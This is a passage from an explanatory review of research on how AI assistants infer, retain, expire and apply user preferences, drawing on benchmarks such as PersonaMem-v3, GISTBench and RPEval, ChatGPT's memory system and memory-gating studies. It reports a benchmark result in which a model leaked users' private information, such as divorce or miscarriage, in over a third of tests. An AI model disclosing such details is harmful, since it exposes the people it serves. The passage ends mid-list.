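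*On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2007) describes a version of BusyBody designed for situations like hers. The program keeps a sample of the person's recent activity and checks whether it would probably make fewer serious mistakes on that sample without a particular old answer. If so, it sets the answer aside without deleting it. It restores the answer when that would likely reduce mistakes again, which is less disruptive than another pop-up because the person has already supplied the information.

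That method needs enough recent activity to show that an answer no longer fits. An assistant deciding whether to ask about a preference has no such record. To estimate how likely the preference is to lapse, the assistant would have to ask the person how long it is likely to last, or draw on how long similar preferences have lasted in other people.

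## Sorting lasting interests from brief ones in a million social-media events

Social-media companies hold records of what large numbers of people liked, watched and skipped, and when. In principle, these records show when people's interests start and how long they usually last, without anyone having to ask them. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns such records into a benchmark for personal assistants. A team from Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT released it in August 2026.

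The benchmark has 200 users and more than a million events over 30 days. Each event has a time, a user ID, hashtags describing the post and one of four labels. The label is explicit positive for likes, saves, shares and comments, explicit negative for dislikes, implicit positive for long views and implicit negative for skips. Skips make up nearly 64% of the events, and explicit actions only about 5%. GPT-5.5 then generated the other details of each user's life, including a name, a job, a calendar and conversations with a chatbot.

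The events come from *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Meta benchmark built to test whether language models can work out a person's interests from the short videos they watch. Several people worked on both projects.

### From a like or a skip to a preference

Someone who likes a clip about a night train to Vienna may be interested in trains, in Austria or in the person who filmed it. GPT-5.5 therefore proposes up to three candidate preferences for each like, dislike or long view, links them to the post's hashtags and gives each a confidence score. Jiang and colleagues expect many of these candidates to be wrong and rely on repetition to filter them out.

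The system treats skips more cautiously, because a user may skip a clip out of dislike, haste or distraction. A single skip never produces a candidate preference, but the system records a dislike if a user skips many similar clips within a short time.

The system then merges similar candidates and looks for support across the user's history. Each explicit event that supports a candidate adds 1 point, and each implicit event adds 0.5. Contradictory events weaken the candidate, though Jiang and colleagues do not say by how much. A positive preference also needs an initial confidence of at least 0.75, and a negative one needs 0.55. The number of points required depends on the type of preference:

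| Type of preference | Points required | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term, explicit evidence | 20 | 20 likes |
| Long-term, implicit evidence | 50 | 100 long views |
| Short-term intent | 3 | 3 likes or 6 long views |

The requirement for a long-term preference is strict. A user with 4,000 events takes about 200 explicit actions in the month, so a preference based only on likes needs a tenth of them. This excludes many accidents, but also real preferences that seldom come up. For example, a woman who takes the night train to her parents every Christmas is unlikely to like 20 clips about night trains in June.

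The system has to classify an interest as a lasting preference or a short-term intent before it knows which threshold applies, so the points can't settle that question. It classifies the interest by subject and timing. A hobby or a taste in design may persist, for example, while an interest tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation may expire. Three likes for night-train clips are therefore enough if the model treats them as a sign that the user is planning a trip, but far too few if it treats them as a sign that the user loves trains.

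Passing curiosity has no category of its own. If the documentary viewer likes three clips in one evening, the system may correctly discard the interest or wrongly record that he is planning a trip.

### One interest under two counting rules

In an example from Fostiropoulos and colleagues, a model infers an interest in "NBA Basketball Highlights" from four clips. The user liked one, shared another, and watched the other two for 90 and 120 seconds. In GISTBench, a second language model first checks that each clip is relevant to the interest. A program then accepts the interest if the clips include at least two explicit positive events, three implicit ones, or one explicit and two implicit. It rejects interests with too many skips or dislikes. The basketball interest passes because the like and the share count as two explicit positive events.

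Under the rule in PersonaMem-v3, the same four events earn 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 points. That is just enough for a short-term intent, if the initial confidence is high enough, but a long-term preference requires 20. Neither total depends on whether the user watched the clips in one evening or over four weeks.

The model also inferred an interest in "Italian Cooking Recipes" from two clips the user had watched and two they had skipped. The inference fails in GISTBench because it needed three long views and had only two. In PersonaMem-v3 it would earn 1 point, before any deduction for the skips.

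Scores depend heavily on the choice of threshold. When Fostiropoulos and colleagues made every GISTBench requirement one step stricter, the best model's score on their own dataset fell from 67.8 to 43.1. When they made every requirement one step looser, it rose to 76.1. The order of the models changed little, so the thresholds matter less for comparing models. But an assistant acts on individual interests, and one more or one fewer event decides whether many of them count. Jiang and colleagues say they found their thresholds empirically for this dataset, but they report no similar test.

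Language models also make mistakes when they count evidence themselves. The GISTBench prompt includes the thresholds and an instruction to cite enough events for each interest, but GPT-5 had a precision of 67.8%, meaning that about a third of the interests it named, averaged across subjects, lacked the required support. DeepSeek-R1 had a higher precision, 82.4%, but found only 43.9% of the interests that at least one of the models could support. An assistant that forms an impression from a long history could easily overstate how often something happened, so having a program do the counting would be safer.

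### Rising, fading and brief interests

Jiang and colleagues then examined how often users engaged with each category of content over the month. They sorted 1,554 sustained trajectories into four types:

| Type | Share | What happens | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 77% | The user keeps returning to the subject | Usually treat it as long-term |
| Diminishing | 13% | Engagement fades | Give the old preference less weight |
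| Emerging | 8% | Engagement grows into a new focus | Notice the change early |
| Bursty | 1% | Engagement spikes briefly | Treat it as an episode unless later evidence supports it |

The shares total 99% because of rounding. A burst is the hardest type to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that it may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event, or the start of a long-term interest. This fits the four-phase model of how interests develop. A week of night-train clips therefore justifies only a tentative note, unless a second such week follows in the autumn.

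Jiang and colleagues counted only sustained trajectories, about eight per user, which leaves out most of what people looked at once or twice. Bursts make up only about 16 of the 1,554 trajectories, or 1%, but this does not mean that brief interests are rare.

Thirty days is also too short to show that a reinforced interest will last. Someone planning a wedding may look at venues every day for a month, and someone with a broken ankle may watch exercise videos for eight weeks. Both interests would count as reinforced, although both have an obvious end. To find out how often reinforced interests last, researchers would need to observe the same people several months later.

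### Dropping an interest that has expired

PersonaMem-v3 has two tests of whether agents notice that a user's short-term intent has expired. In the first, the agent ranks posts for the user's feed before and after the intent expires, and should use the intent only while it is active. The score, NDCG@5, depends on what the agent puts in the first five places. If only one post is right, the agent scores 100 for placing it first, about 63 for second, about 39 for fifth, and 0 for anything lower.

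In the second test, the agent answers a question after a preference has changed or an intent has expired. A language model judges the answer and records whether the agent relied on the outdated preference.

Jiang and colleagues tested four models, all of which now have successors. Some received the user's full history of about 400,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Others worked from a summary they had written themselves, from facts retrieved by the memory program Mem0, or from searches of the user's files.

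| Model and source of information | Ranking posts before and after expiry | Answering after a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full history | 56.4 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.5, own summary | 46.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Mem0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.5, file search | 60.3 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | 51.3 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, own summary | 44.9 | 67.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, file search | 46.2 | 65.7 |
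| Claude Sonnet 4.6, file search | 52.6 | 64.6 |

The ranking score combines using an intent in time with dropping it later, so a low score could come from either failure. A score of 60.3 therefore does not mean that the agent dropped 60.3% of the expired intents. The second test also measured more directly how often agents relied on outdated preferences. GPT-5.5 did so in 25.7% of cases when it worked from its own summary and in 51.4% when it used Mem0. For the agents that searched files, the rate was between 37% and 40%.

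GPT-5.5's own summary led to the best answers but one of the lowest scores for ranking. Jiang and colleagues found that summaries preserve broad tastes but lose details that help distinguish similar posts. That could explain how a model avoids an old subject in conversation but still ranks a feed badly.

Agents brought up outdated preferences, including car shipping, cruise planning, Spanish practice and resin art. Car shipping ends when the car arrives, but people can practise Spanish for decades. A month of records may not show whether someone has given it up or just been busy. The benchmark relies on an expected end time for each intent, and nobody asked users whether their interest had ended. An agent that suggested a resin workshop would lose marks even if a real person would have welcomed it.

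### Ten people in one history

A more serious problem is that the 200 users are not individual people. To protect privacy, Fostiropoulos and colleagues built each synthetic user in GISTBench from a group:

1. They found at least ten people who had engaged with the same ten clusters of interests.
2. They pooled those people's events from a 30-day period.
3. They shuffled the pooled events to break up patterns in time and patterns specific to one person.
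4. They drew a random sample of the events and treated it as one user's history.

Jiang and colleagues describe the same pooling and say that it preserves no individual's traceable trajectory. Yet they refer to "anonymized real users" and present the four types of trajectory as changes in real people's preferences, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

It is also unclear what the times in PersonaMem-v3 represent. Every event has a time, but GISTBench's published format includes only a user number, a description of the video and the type of interaction. Meta may have kept the original times and shuffled only the order of the list, in which case the times are real but belong to different people. If the times were added after the shuffle, they contain no information about how anyone's interests changed.

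Even if the times are real, pooling people's histories can make brief interests look like a lasting one. Suppose ten people watch the documentary about sleeping cars on different dates. Each watches ten night-train clips over the next three days and then loses interest. The pooled history contains night-train clips throughout the month. If the sample includes them all, the 100 long views earn 50 points, which is enough for a long-term preference that none of the ten people had.

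Pooling can hide real changes too. If one person switches from flying to taking trains, nine other people's steady habits may hide the change. An interest could also appear to fade because the person who had it stopped using the app.

How the groups were chosen also favours steady interests. Their members had engaged with the same ten clusters, so those subjects are probably common throughout the pooled history. Shuffling real timestamps among the events would also spread each subject evenly over the month. The 77% of trajectories that look reinforced may therefore be due in large part to how Meta built the data.

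The timing cannot show how any one person's interests changed. PersonaMem-v3 can still test whether an agent responds correctly to a dated record with answers fixed in advance. But it cannot show how likely a preference is to lapse, which an assistant would need to know to decide whether a question is worth asking. Fostiropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that GISTBench takes a single snapshot of each user and that detecting changes in interests would require following users over time.

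### Comparing the inferences with a survey

Fostiropoulos and colleagues had eight models infer interests from the separate histories of 593 real people. They then checked how many of the inferred interests matched those the people had reported in a survey inside the product.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest precision, with 62.3% of the interests it inferred matching one that the person had reported. It also found 60.0% of the reported interests. The other models' precision ranged from 43.1% to 59.5%. Some of the unmatched interests were presumably wrong, but others may have been real and people forgot to list them or preferred not to mention them.

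The researchers also checked whether the models that did well in the survey comparison did well on GISTBench's own measures. Across eight models, the rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the two smallest models did worst on both, and the published scores for the other six show almost no correlation. The survey is therefore weak evidence that counting events identifies the interests people would report.

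It is even weaker support for the thresholds in PersonaMem-v3, which are much higher than those in GISTBench and apply to pooled users whom nobody can survey. A match also doesn't show how long an interest will last or whether the person wants more of it.

### Repetition and endorsement

Even if a platform had reliable records of one person over several years, repetition could establish that a habit had lasted, but the person might still not approve of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl because the guest seems to love chips, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

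Kleinberg and colleagues develop the point with a model of someone scrolling through a feed. The person has an impulsive side, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective side, which considers whether to stay. After each item, the reflective side still has something to gain from another with probability *q*. Once it has nothing more to gain, the impulsive side may keep the person scrolling, with probability *p* at each step. The researchers call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

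Let *v* be the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested, and *W* the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The expected number of items viewed is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first term is the number of items the person wanted, and the second is the number they viewed after they had had enough. The expected benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

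Each wanted item brings *v* − *W*, and each unwanted one costs *W*. In the following example, *v* is 3 and *W* is 1 for both feeds:

| | Useful feed | Moreish feed |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| *p* | 0 | 0.75 |
| Items wanted | 5 | 2 |
| Further items viewed | 0 | 3 |
| Total items viewed | 5 | 5 |
| Benefit to the person | 5 × 2 = 10 | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 |

The person views five items in both cases but gains ten times as much from the useful feed. A platform that measures only the length of the visit cannot tell the two feeds apart. If *p* in the moreish feed rises above 0.8, the expected benefit becomes negative and the reflective side stops opening the app, so someone's use can keep growing until they quit.

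The points in PersonaMem-v3 have the same weakness. A long view earns half a point even if the person later regrets it, and content that is hard to stop watching gets more long views, so it reaches the 50-point threshold sooner. A higher threshold would exclude more accidental views, but not a habit the person wants to break. Likes are more deliberate, so it makes sense to give them more weight, but a person can like a post without wanting to spend more time on the subject.

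Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, a platform that maximises engagement will also come close to maximising the benefit to users. This suggests that an assistant should treat some behaviour as better evidence than other behaviour. Hotel bookings, for example, are probably better evidence than late-night scrolling, because few people book hotels compulsively.

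The model also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. This assumption is as open to dispute as always favoring choices made in advance.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what people said they wanted to see with a feed based on engagement. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

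Participants saw the tweets from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets. Among political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also contained more expressions of anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24.

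Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The extra time was therefore a poor sign that people wanted the tweets they were shown, especially the political ones. But the ratings differed only slightly, and the algorithm did slightly better overall. The audit supports trusting engagement less for some subjects than for others, but PersonaMem-v3 uses fixed thresholds that don't vary by subject.

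Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the person's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may, on reflection, endorse a feed that mostly agrees with them, so following their stated preferences also has drawbacks.

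The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also judged individual tweets at one point in time, which gives little evidence of what they would want months later. Answers given while reading tweets for a paid study are only a rough measure of endorsement. Newer work on the platform, now called X, covers more topics and values. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 US users and described engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

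### The case for behavioural data

One large advantage of behaviour over answers is that it can be collected without interrupting anyone. The record also grows when an assistant seldom asks questions, as is the case for most assistants in ATRBench. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observation, and Milli and colleagues note that real platforms rarely learn what users say they want.

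Behaviour also reveals preferences people never mention. Someone may skip every video with loud music without thinking of this as a preference, and so would not bring it up in an interview. The assistant can also see a change in behaviour before the person thinks to mention it.

But some of what people never mention is private. Jiang and colleagues inferred hidden worries and medical concerns from the events, and added invented events such as a divorce or a miscarriage to test whether agents would be discreet. When given the full history, Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of the tests that involved such events.

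Past behaviour can also be a weak guide to what someone will do next. In another PersonaMem-v3 test, agents ranked 16 posts, one of which the user was about to engage with. The agents scored between 25.2 and 35.3 on the same 100-point scale, where a random order would average about 18. Pooling users may have made the task harder, since the next event could come from a different person.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a few survey answers to find where engagement and satisfaction go together, and relying on behaviour in those cases. An assistant could do something similar for one person. If someone has watched night-train clips in several separate months, the assistant has good reason to ask whether it should look at trains first when planning a trip. The answer can show whether the person wants to travel by night train or just enjoys the videos.

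## How assistant memory filters passing remarks and handles changed preferences

An assistant that asks about or infers a user's interest in night trains has to decide what to write down, and later what to do when the note is out of date. ChatGPT makes these decisions for a very large number of people. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, describes how ChatGPT's memory now works.

### What ChatGPT keeps and rewrites

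The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, stored short notes called saved memories. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue, such as being told to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Anything it didn't write down was lost. The notes went out of date, and according to the technology site Thurrott, they could also contradict one another.

In April 2025 OpenAI added dreaming, a background process that composes a memory from past conversations. This let ChatGPT pick up things people mentioned in passing, but it was not good enough to replace saved memories. Dreaming V3, the June 2026 version, extends the same process.

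OpenAI describes three kinds of preference that the memory should hold. Some are instructions about the conversation, such as not to mention a certain person again. Others are personal preferences and constraints, such as being vegetarian. The rest are facts that make some answers more relevant, such as living near San Francisco. In the announcement's main example, ChatGPT has learned from earlier travel planning that a user enjoys wildlife photography, needs strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. It then uses these details to plan a few free days in Singapore.

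The Singapore trip itself is a short-term intent, and dreaming rewrites its entry as time passes, from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July ...". When the memory was out of date, someone who was already home and asked for a takeaway got a list of restaurants in Singapore.

This works best when an interest has a known end date. ChatGPT can treat the wedding in Vienna as past once its date goes by, but a question about night trains prompted by a documentary has no such date. And if the person cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the rewritten entry would presumably record a journey that did not happen.

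In ChatGPT's settings, users can read a summary of its memory and correct, dismiss or add details. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports that they can also tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. The announcement leaves the details of these controls to a separate help page.

The summary shows only the highlights, and people have to ask ChatGPT for anything more. Someone who sees a wrong inference in the summary, such as "enjoys train travel", can dismiss it. If the inference is too minor to appear there, they have to suspect it exists before they can ask about it.

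OpenAI evaluates the memory on three goals: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and staying current. It reports that the new version does better on all three. None directly covers leaving a true, current memory out of an answer where it does not belong.

### Rules for keeping and dropping

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback*, study the step before any rewriting. Memory programs typically extract many small facts from each conversation, and a gate decides whether to store each one. The researchers wrote a set of rules for a language model acting as the gate. It should keep:

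- concrete preferences, such as liking one thing better than another
- plans, goals and decisions the person has committed to
- constraints, such as budget, health or schedule
- people and pets who recur in the person's life
- stable facts, such as a job or an ongoing project

Under the instructions, the model should drop small talk, momentary states such as being tired, statements that would apply to anyone, near-duplicates, and thoughts about things the person hasn't decided on. It should keep anything that plausibly fits the first list while the memory has plenty of room, but only what it is confident will matter when the memory is nearly full.

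The question "Are there night trains to Vienna?" can leave different facts behind, depending on what else the person said. Applied by hand, the rules give roughly these results:

| Extracted fact | Closest rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids flying and takes the train instead | Concrete preference | Keep |
| Is going to a cousin's wedding in Vienna in May | Plan the person has committed to | Keep |
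| Might take a sleeper one day, after seeing a documentary | Undecided musing | Drop |
| Asked about night trains to Vienna | No clear match | Probably drop |

The rules handle the documentary viewer well if he mentions the documentary. They are less helpful for separating a lasting preference from a short-term intent, because they keep both and do not require an end date. Something like dreaming would have to retire the memory of the wedding in May.

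The bare question is the hardest case. Dropping it the first time is reasonable, but the gate would probably drop repeats too, so the assistant would have no record that the user had asked about sleeping cars five times. Timing also matters, because a model with an almost empty memory might keep a question that it would drop six months later.

### Learning from what was kept

The written rules are the same for everyone, but people differ in what they come back to. Ji and colleagues therefore also built a gate that learns from each person instead of using those rules. It treats a fact as useful if the assistant retrieves it in a later conversation and a language model judges that it helped with the answer.

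This feedback is available only for facts the gate stores. For example, the trip to Milan may eventually show whether "prefers night trains" was useful for planning it, but only if the gate stored that fact. Researchers call this kind of problem apple tasting, because a shopper learns whether an apple is good only by buying it.

The feedback also comes late. The researchers used two sets of synthetic conversations with 20 users each. In the longer set, the average user had about 150 conversations, which produced 2,450 facts. Only 19.9% of the facts were ever useful, and it took an average of 30 conversations before a useful fact was first used. In the shorter set, the figures were 14.2% and 13 conversations. An unused fact may therefore be worthless, or it may not have been needed yet.

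To decide when a fact is worth storing, the researchers give each outcome a value. Storing a useful fact earns *b*, storing a useless one costs *c*, and discarding a useful one costs *d*. Discarding a useless fact costs nothing. If *η* is the probability that the fact will be useful, storing it is better on average when

*ηb* − (1 − *η*)*c* ≥ −*ηd*

They scale the three values to add up to 1, which reduces the condition to *η* ≥ *c*. If the penalty for storing a useless fact is 0.2, for example, the gate should keep any fact with at least a 20% chance of being useful, so it can be right to keep a fact that will probably never matter.

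The gate does not know *η*, so it estimates it from the fact's wording. It turns each fact into a list of numbers *x* that represents its meaning, and learns a weight for each number. It then computes

score(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *α* √(*x*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*x*)

The first term is the estimate, where *w* is the learned weights. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, where *V* summarises the facts the gate has already stored and *α* scales the bonus. The bonus is large for unfamiliar kinds of fact and shrinks as the gate stores more like them. The gate therefore keeps some doubtful facts to learn about them.

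To deal with the delay, the gate waits for a fixed number of conversations and counts a fact as unused if it hasn't been used by then. This makes every kind of fact look less useful than it is, so the gate lowers its threshold to match. Suppose 60% of useful facts are first used within the waiting period. A fact with a 20% chance of being useful then has only a 12% chance of being used in that period, so the gate lowers the threshold from 0.20 to 0.12.

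A new user has no history, so the gate starts with weights learned from 15 other users. Ji and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost compared with a gate that already knew the person's true weights. Up to constants and logarithms, the total loss over *T* decisions is at most the smaller of

*Tε* and (*d*√*T* + *md*)/*κ*

In this formula, *ε* is how far the starting weights are from the person's own, *d* is now the number of features in *x*, *m* is the waiting period and *κ* is the share of useful facts whose usefulness becomes apparent during that period. At first the loss is small because the person resembles other people. In the long run it grows only with the square root of *T*, so the average loss per decision approaches zero. The proof assumes that the kinds of facts a person reuses never change, an assumption the researchers say future work should relax.

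In the tests, each memory had a fixed number of slots, and a new fact pushed out the oldest one when the memory was full. The score was the percentage of later uses for which the needed fact was still there. These are the results for the longer conversations:

| How the gate decided | 120 slots | 500 slots | 1,000 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 20.2 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5 mini with the written rules | 18.6 | 45.6 | 62.9 |
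| Learned from this user only | 20.8 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Learned from other users only | 24.7 | 55.2 | 75.0 |
| Learned from others, then from this user | 25.2 | 56.1 | 76.5 |
| Oracle that knew which facts would be used | 54.3 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

The written rules did worse than keeping everything at every memory size, except in the shorter conversations with very little space, where they scored 23.9 against 17.4 with 60 slots. The sensible-sounding rules evidently discarded many facts that the simulated users came back to. People may return to a momentary remark a week later and never mention a firm preference again.

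The learned gate did better, but its lead over keeping everything was at most about five points here, and the oracle was far ahead of both. When there were few slots, most of the gain came from other users' data. Consistent with this, a simple classifier in a separate check ranked useful facts above useless ones 67% of the time when trained on other people and 72% when trained on the same person, compared with 50% by chance. At least among synthetic users, what people reuse is partly personal and partly common to everyone.

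The usefulness label is informative but noisy. When the researchers placed facts in front of a model again, those labelled useful scored an average of 0.48 for how much the answer drew on them, on a scale from 0 to 1, while facts without the label scored 0.12. A more important problem is that the only harm a useless fact does in this test is to take up a slot, whereas in a real conversation a model may use it.

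### Ignoring a preference that is true

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when given a stored preference. In its opening example, a person who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. The preference is true and concerns music, so a memory search would find it, but it should not affect the answer.

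Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs everyday requests with preferences and gives each pair one of three labels. "Ignore" means the preference has no bearing on the request. "Support" means the answer should reflect it alongside more general suggestions. "Dominate" means the answer should be built around it. For someone who likes night trains, the label might be "ignore" for a question about packing for Vienna and "support" for a general question about getting to Milan, and it would be "dominate" for a request for "my usual kind of journey."

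GPT-4.1 generated the requests and then wrote preferences to fit each label. People checked over 1,000 of the pairs, agreed on about 92% of them at first, and settled on a final test set of 953. The models saw one preference and one request, along with a reminder to judge whether the preference applied. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which they chose the right label:

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Overall |
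|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 | 38 |

All four models have long had successors, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, but the pattern is still informative. The models seldom overlooked a relevant preference, but they also applied most of the irrelevant ones. When three to eight irrelevant preferences were present at once, people ignored all of them 75% of the time. No model did so more than 12% of the time, and GPT-5 never did.

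Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model did worst of all, so results from four models only weakly support a trend.

When the models wrote full answers, two kinds of error were most common. Some answers contained only suggestions that matched the person's preference, although others would have suited them too. Other answers mixed tailored and general suggestions when the person needed just one kind. Both errors are forms of over-personalization and are easy to miss, because an answer about night trains, for example, looks attentive to someone who likes them.

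The researchers' remedy is to reason about why the person phrased the request as they did. Let *i* be a possible intent, such as wanting the preference used or ignored, *q* the request and *m* the memory. By Bayes' rule,

P(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ P(*q* | *i*, *m*) × P(*i* | *m*)

For each possible intent, a model generates the request the person would have made, then ranks the intents by how close that wording is to the actual request. It ranks them again by how plausible each one is given the memory alone, and the intent with the best combined rank is selected. For example, someone who wanted a night train to Milan would probably have mentioned trains or sleeping. If she asked for the fastest way to arrive by noon, the wording suggests ignoring her remembered preference for night trains.

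With several preferences in memory, this method raised the share of requests in which a model treated every preference correctly from 1% to 24%, and reduced the severity of errors by about a quarter. On difficult cases from a large commercial assistant, it handled 83% of preferences correctly. Feng and colleagues describe this as resolving about 80% of the failures, but a model without the method already got 55% right on the same cases. Simply reminding the model to check whether each preference applied lowered that figure to 24%.

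### Fewer kinds of answer

A preference can also narrow an answer without making it wrong. MemBubble, by Tan and colleagues, found that answers were less varied with five memory methods. To find the cause, it compared three situations, in which the model saw the request alone, the request with the full conversation history, or the request with what a memory program had retrieved. For example, someone who preferred Python for one kind of cloud service might ask which programming language to use for something else.

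Each model answered every request ten times, and another model sorted the ten answers into kinds that differed in substance. GPT-6 Sol averaged 3.67 kinds of answer without any history, 3.54 with the full history, and 2.16 with the memory program Mem0. Across six models, the full history left the average variety of answers about the same, though variety fell for some models and rose for others.

This suggests that how the information is processed matters more than the information itself. In the full history, the remark about Python appears among dozens of conversations on other subjects. A memory program turns it into a short statement and places it next to the request. With a memory program, all ten answers were of the same kind for about 34% of requests, compared with 6% without any history.

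Of the five programs, MemoryOS reduced the variety of answers the least, by 22% compared with no history, as measured by entropy. Mem0 reduced it by 47%. As the number of unrelated conversations in the history rose from none to 100, the loss fell from 1.27 kinds of answer to 0.40 with MemoryOS, but only from 1.24 to 0.93 with Mem0. Months of varied use may therefore weaken the effect without removing it.

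Users could not easily undo the narrowing. Telling the model to give diverse answers had little effect. Rewording the request in ten ways increased variety both with and without memory, so the gap between the two remained. Making the model's word choice more random did not close the gap either, and more reasoning tended to reduce variety slightly.

Memory can reduce the variety of answers without making them worse. In OpenAI's Singapore example, ChatGPT ranks hawker centres (open-air food halls) last of five suggestions because the person dislikes cramped seating. That person may be grateful, or may have been willing to put up with a crowded table for a famous dish. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people could disagree about whether a given preference applies to a request. MemBubble measures how much memory changes the range of answers, but the right amount of change depends on what the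 person wanted. Mistakes matter more when an assistant treats a stored preference as permission to act.

### When an old preference wins

When a user's preference changes, the assistant may see both the old and new versions and has to use the new one. Agents in PersonaMem-v3 often relied on the old one.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in 1,200 constructed conversations about meals, music and learning styles. In each conversation, a person states a preference, changes it one to six times, and talks about other things. At the end, the model has to give the current preference, with the whole conversation available to it.

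The small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in 47.1% of conversations with one superseded preference and in 31.7% of those with six. Most of its errors were outdated answers about the right preference, such as "visual" for someone who had switched from visual learning to reading.

Half of the conversations, however, had an extra sentence near the end in which the person said they were "still thinking about" the old option when comparing choices. The researchers counted this as a reminder, but a reader could reasonably take it as renewed interest. When one preference had been replaced, the model was right in 73% of conversations without the sentence and 21% with it. The 47.1% figure averages these two groups, and in the second group the answer scored as wrong is defensible.

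Guo and colleagues tested this by changing the sentence to say that the old choice was no longer current. Across all the conversations containing the sentence, Qwen's accuracy rose from 12% to 63%, and the larger GPT-4o's rose from 80% to 99%. This suggests that the original wording caused much of the failure.

In another test, the researchers moved a clearly outdated mention closer to the question and changed nothing else. Qwen then gave an old value in 37% of conversations, up from 15%, while GPT-4o never did. An assistant built on a weak model could start suggesting night trains again because the person had recently mentioned giving them up.

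Newer models handle simple changes well. When the researchers replaced a value 256 times, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases even when it could reason briefly, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right. Frontier models did poorly on a much harder task, in which 2,048 operations moved items between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though both got all 40 right when given the final state. People rarely change their travel preferences in such intricate ways, so this result is more relevant to long records of an agent's work than to conversations.

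The open models still represented the new preference internally when they answered with the old one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state. On these errors, the classifier gave the correct value an average probability of 85% for Qwen, compared with at most about 6% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The models seem to fail at choosing the current value over the old ones. When Qwen answered wrongly, its attention (the weighting that determines which earlier words influence the next one) favoured the old values more.

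A simplified model shows why repeated changes make this worse. Let *s* be the attention score of the current value and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ the scores of *k* old ones. The chance of selecting the current value is

e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₖ)

Suppose the current value gets twice the weight of any old one. A model then picks it with probability 2/3 when there is one old value, but only 2/8 when there are six, even though it still has the most weight of any single value. Real models have many layers and did not decline this steeply, but the old values can together outweigh the new one even if none does alone.

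Redirecting attention towards the current value raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 42% to 89%, while simply restating that value before the question raised it to 65%. For four of the seven models tested, however, restating worked better. Both remedies require a program to identify the current value first. In these conversations a program could do so by searching for set phrases, because the person stated every change outright. That search would miss a change the person never mentioned, such as a new parent no longer wanting night trains.

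### Storing the change itself

An assistant could avoid the competition by deleting old preferences, but it would also lose information. If someone gives up night trains because of a back injury, the old preference may return when the injury heals. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a memory program that keeps ordinary facts and also stores each change as a record with five parts:

(old state, new state, type of change, reason, valid from)

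For the injured traveller, the record might hold the old preference ("takes night trains"), the new one ("takes daytime trains"), the label "replaced", the reason ("cannot sleep on a narrow bed since hurting her back") and a date in October. A model that reads this record does not have to infer which preference is newer or why it changed.

The program creates and uses these records in four steps:

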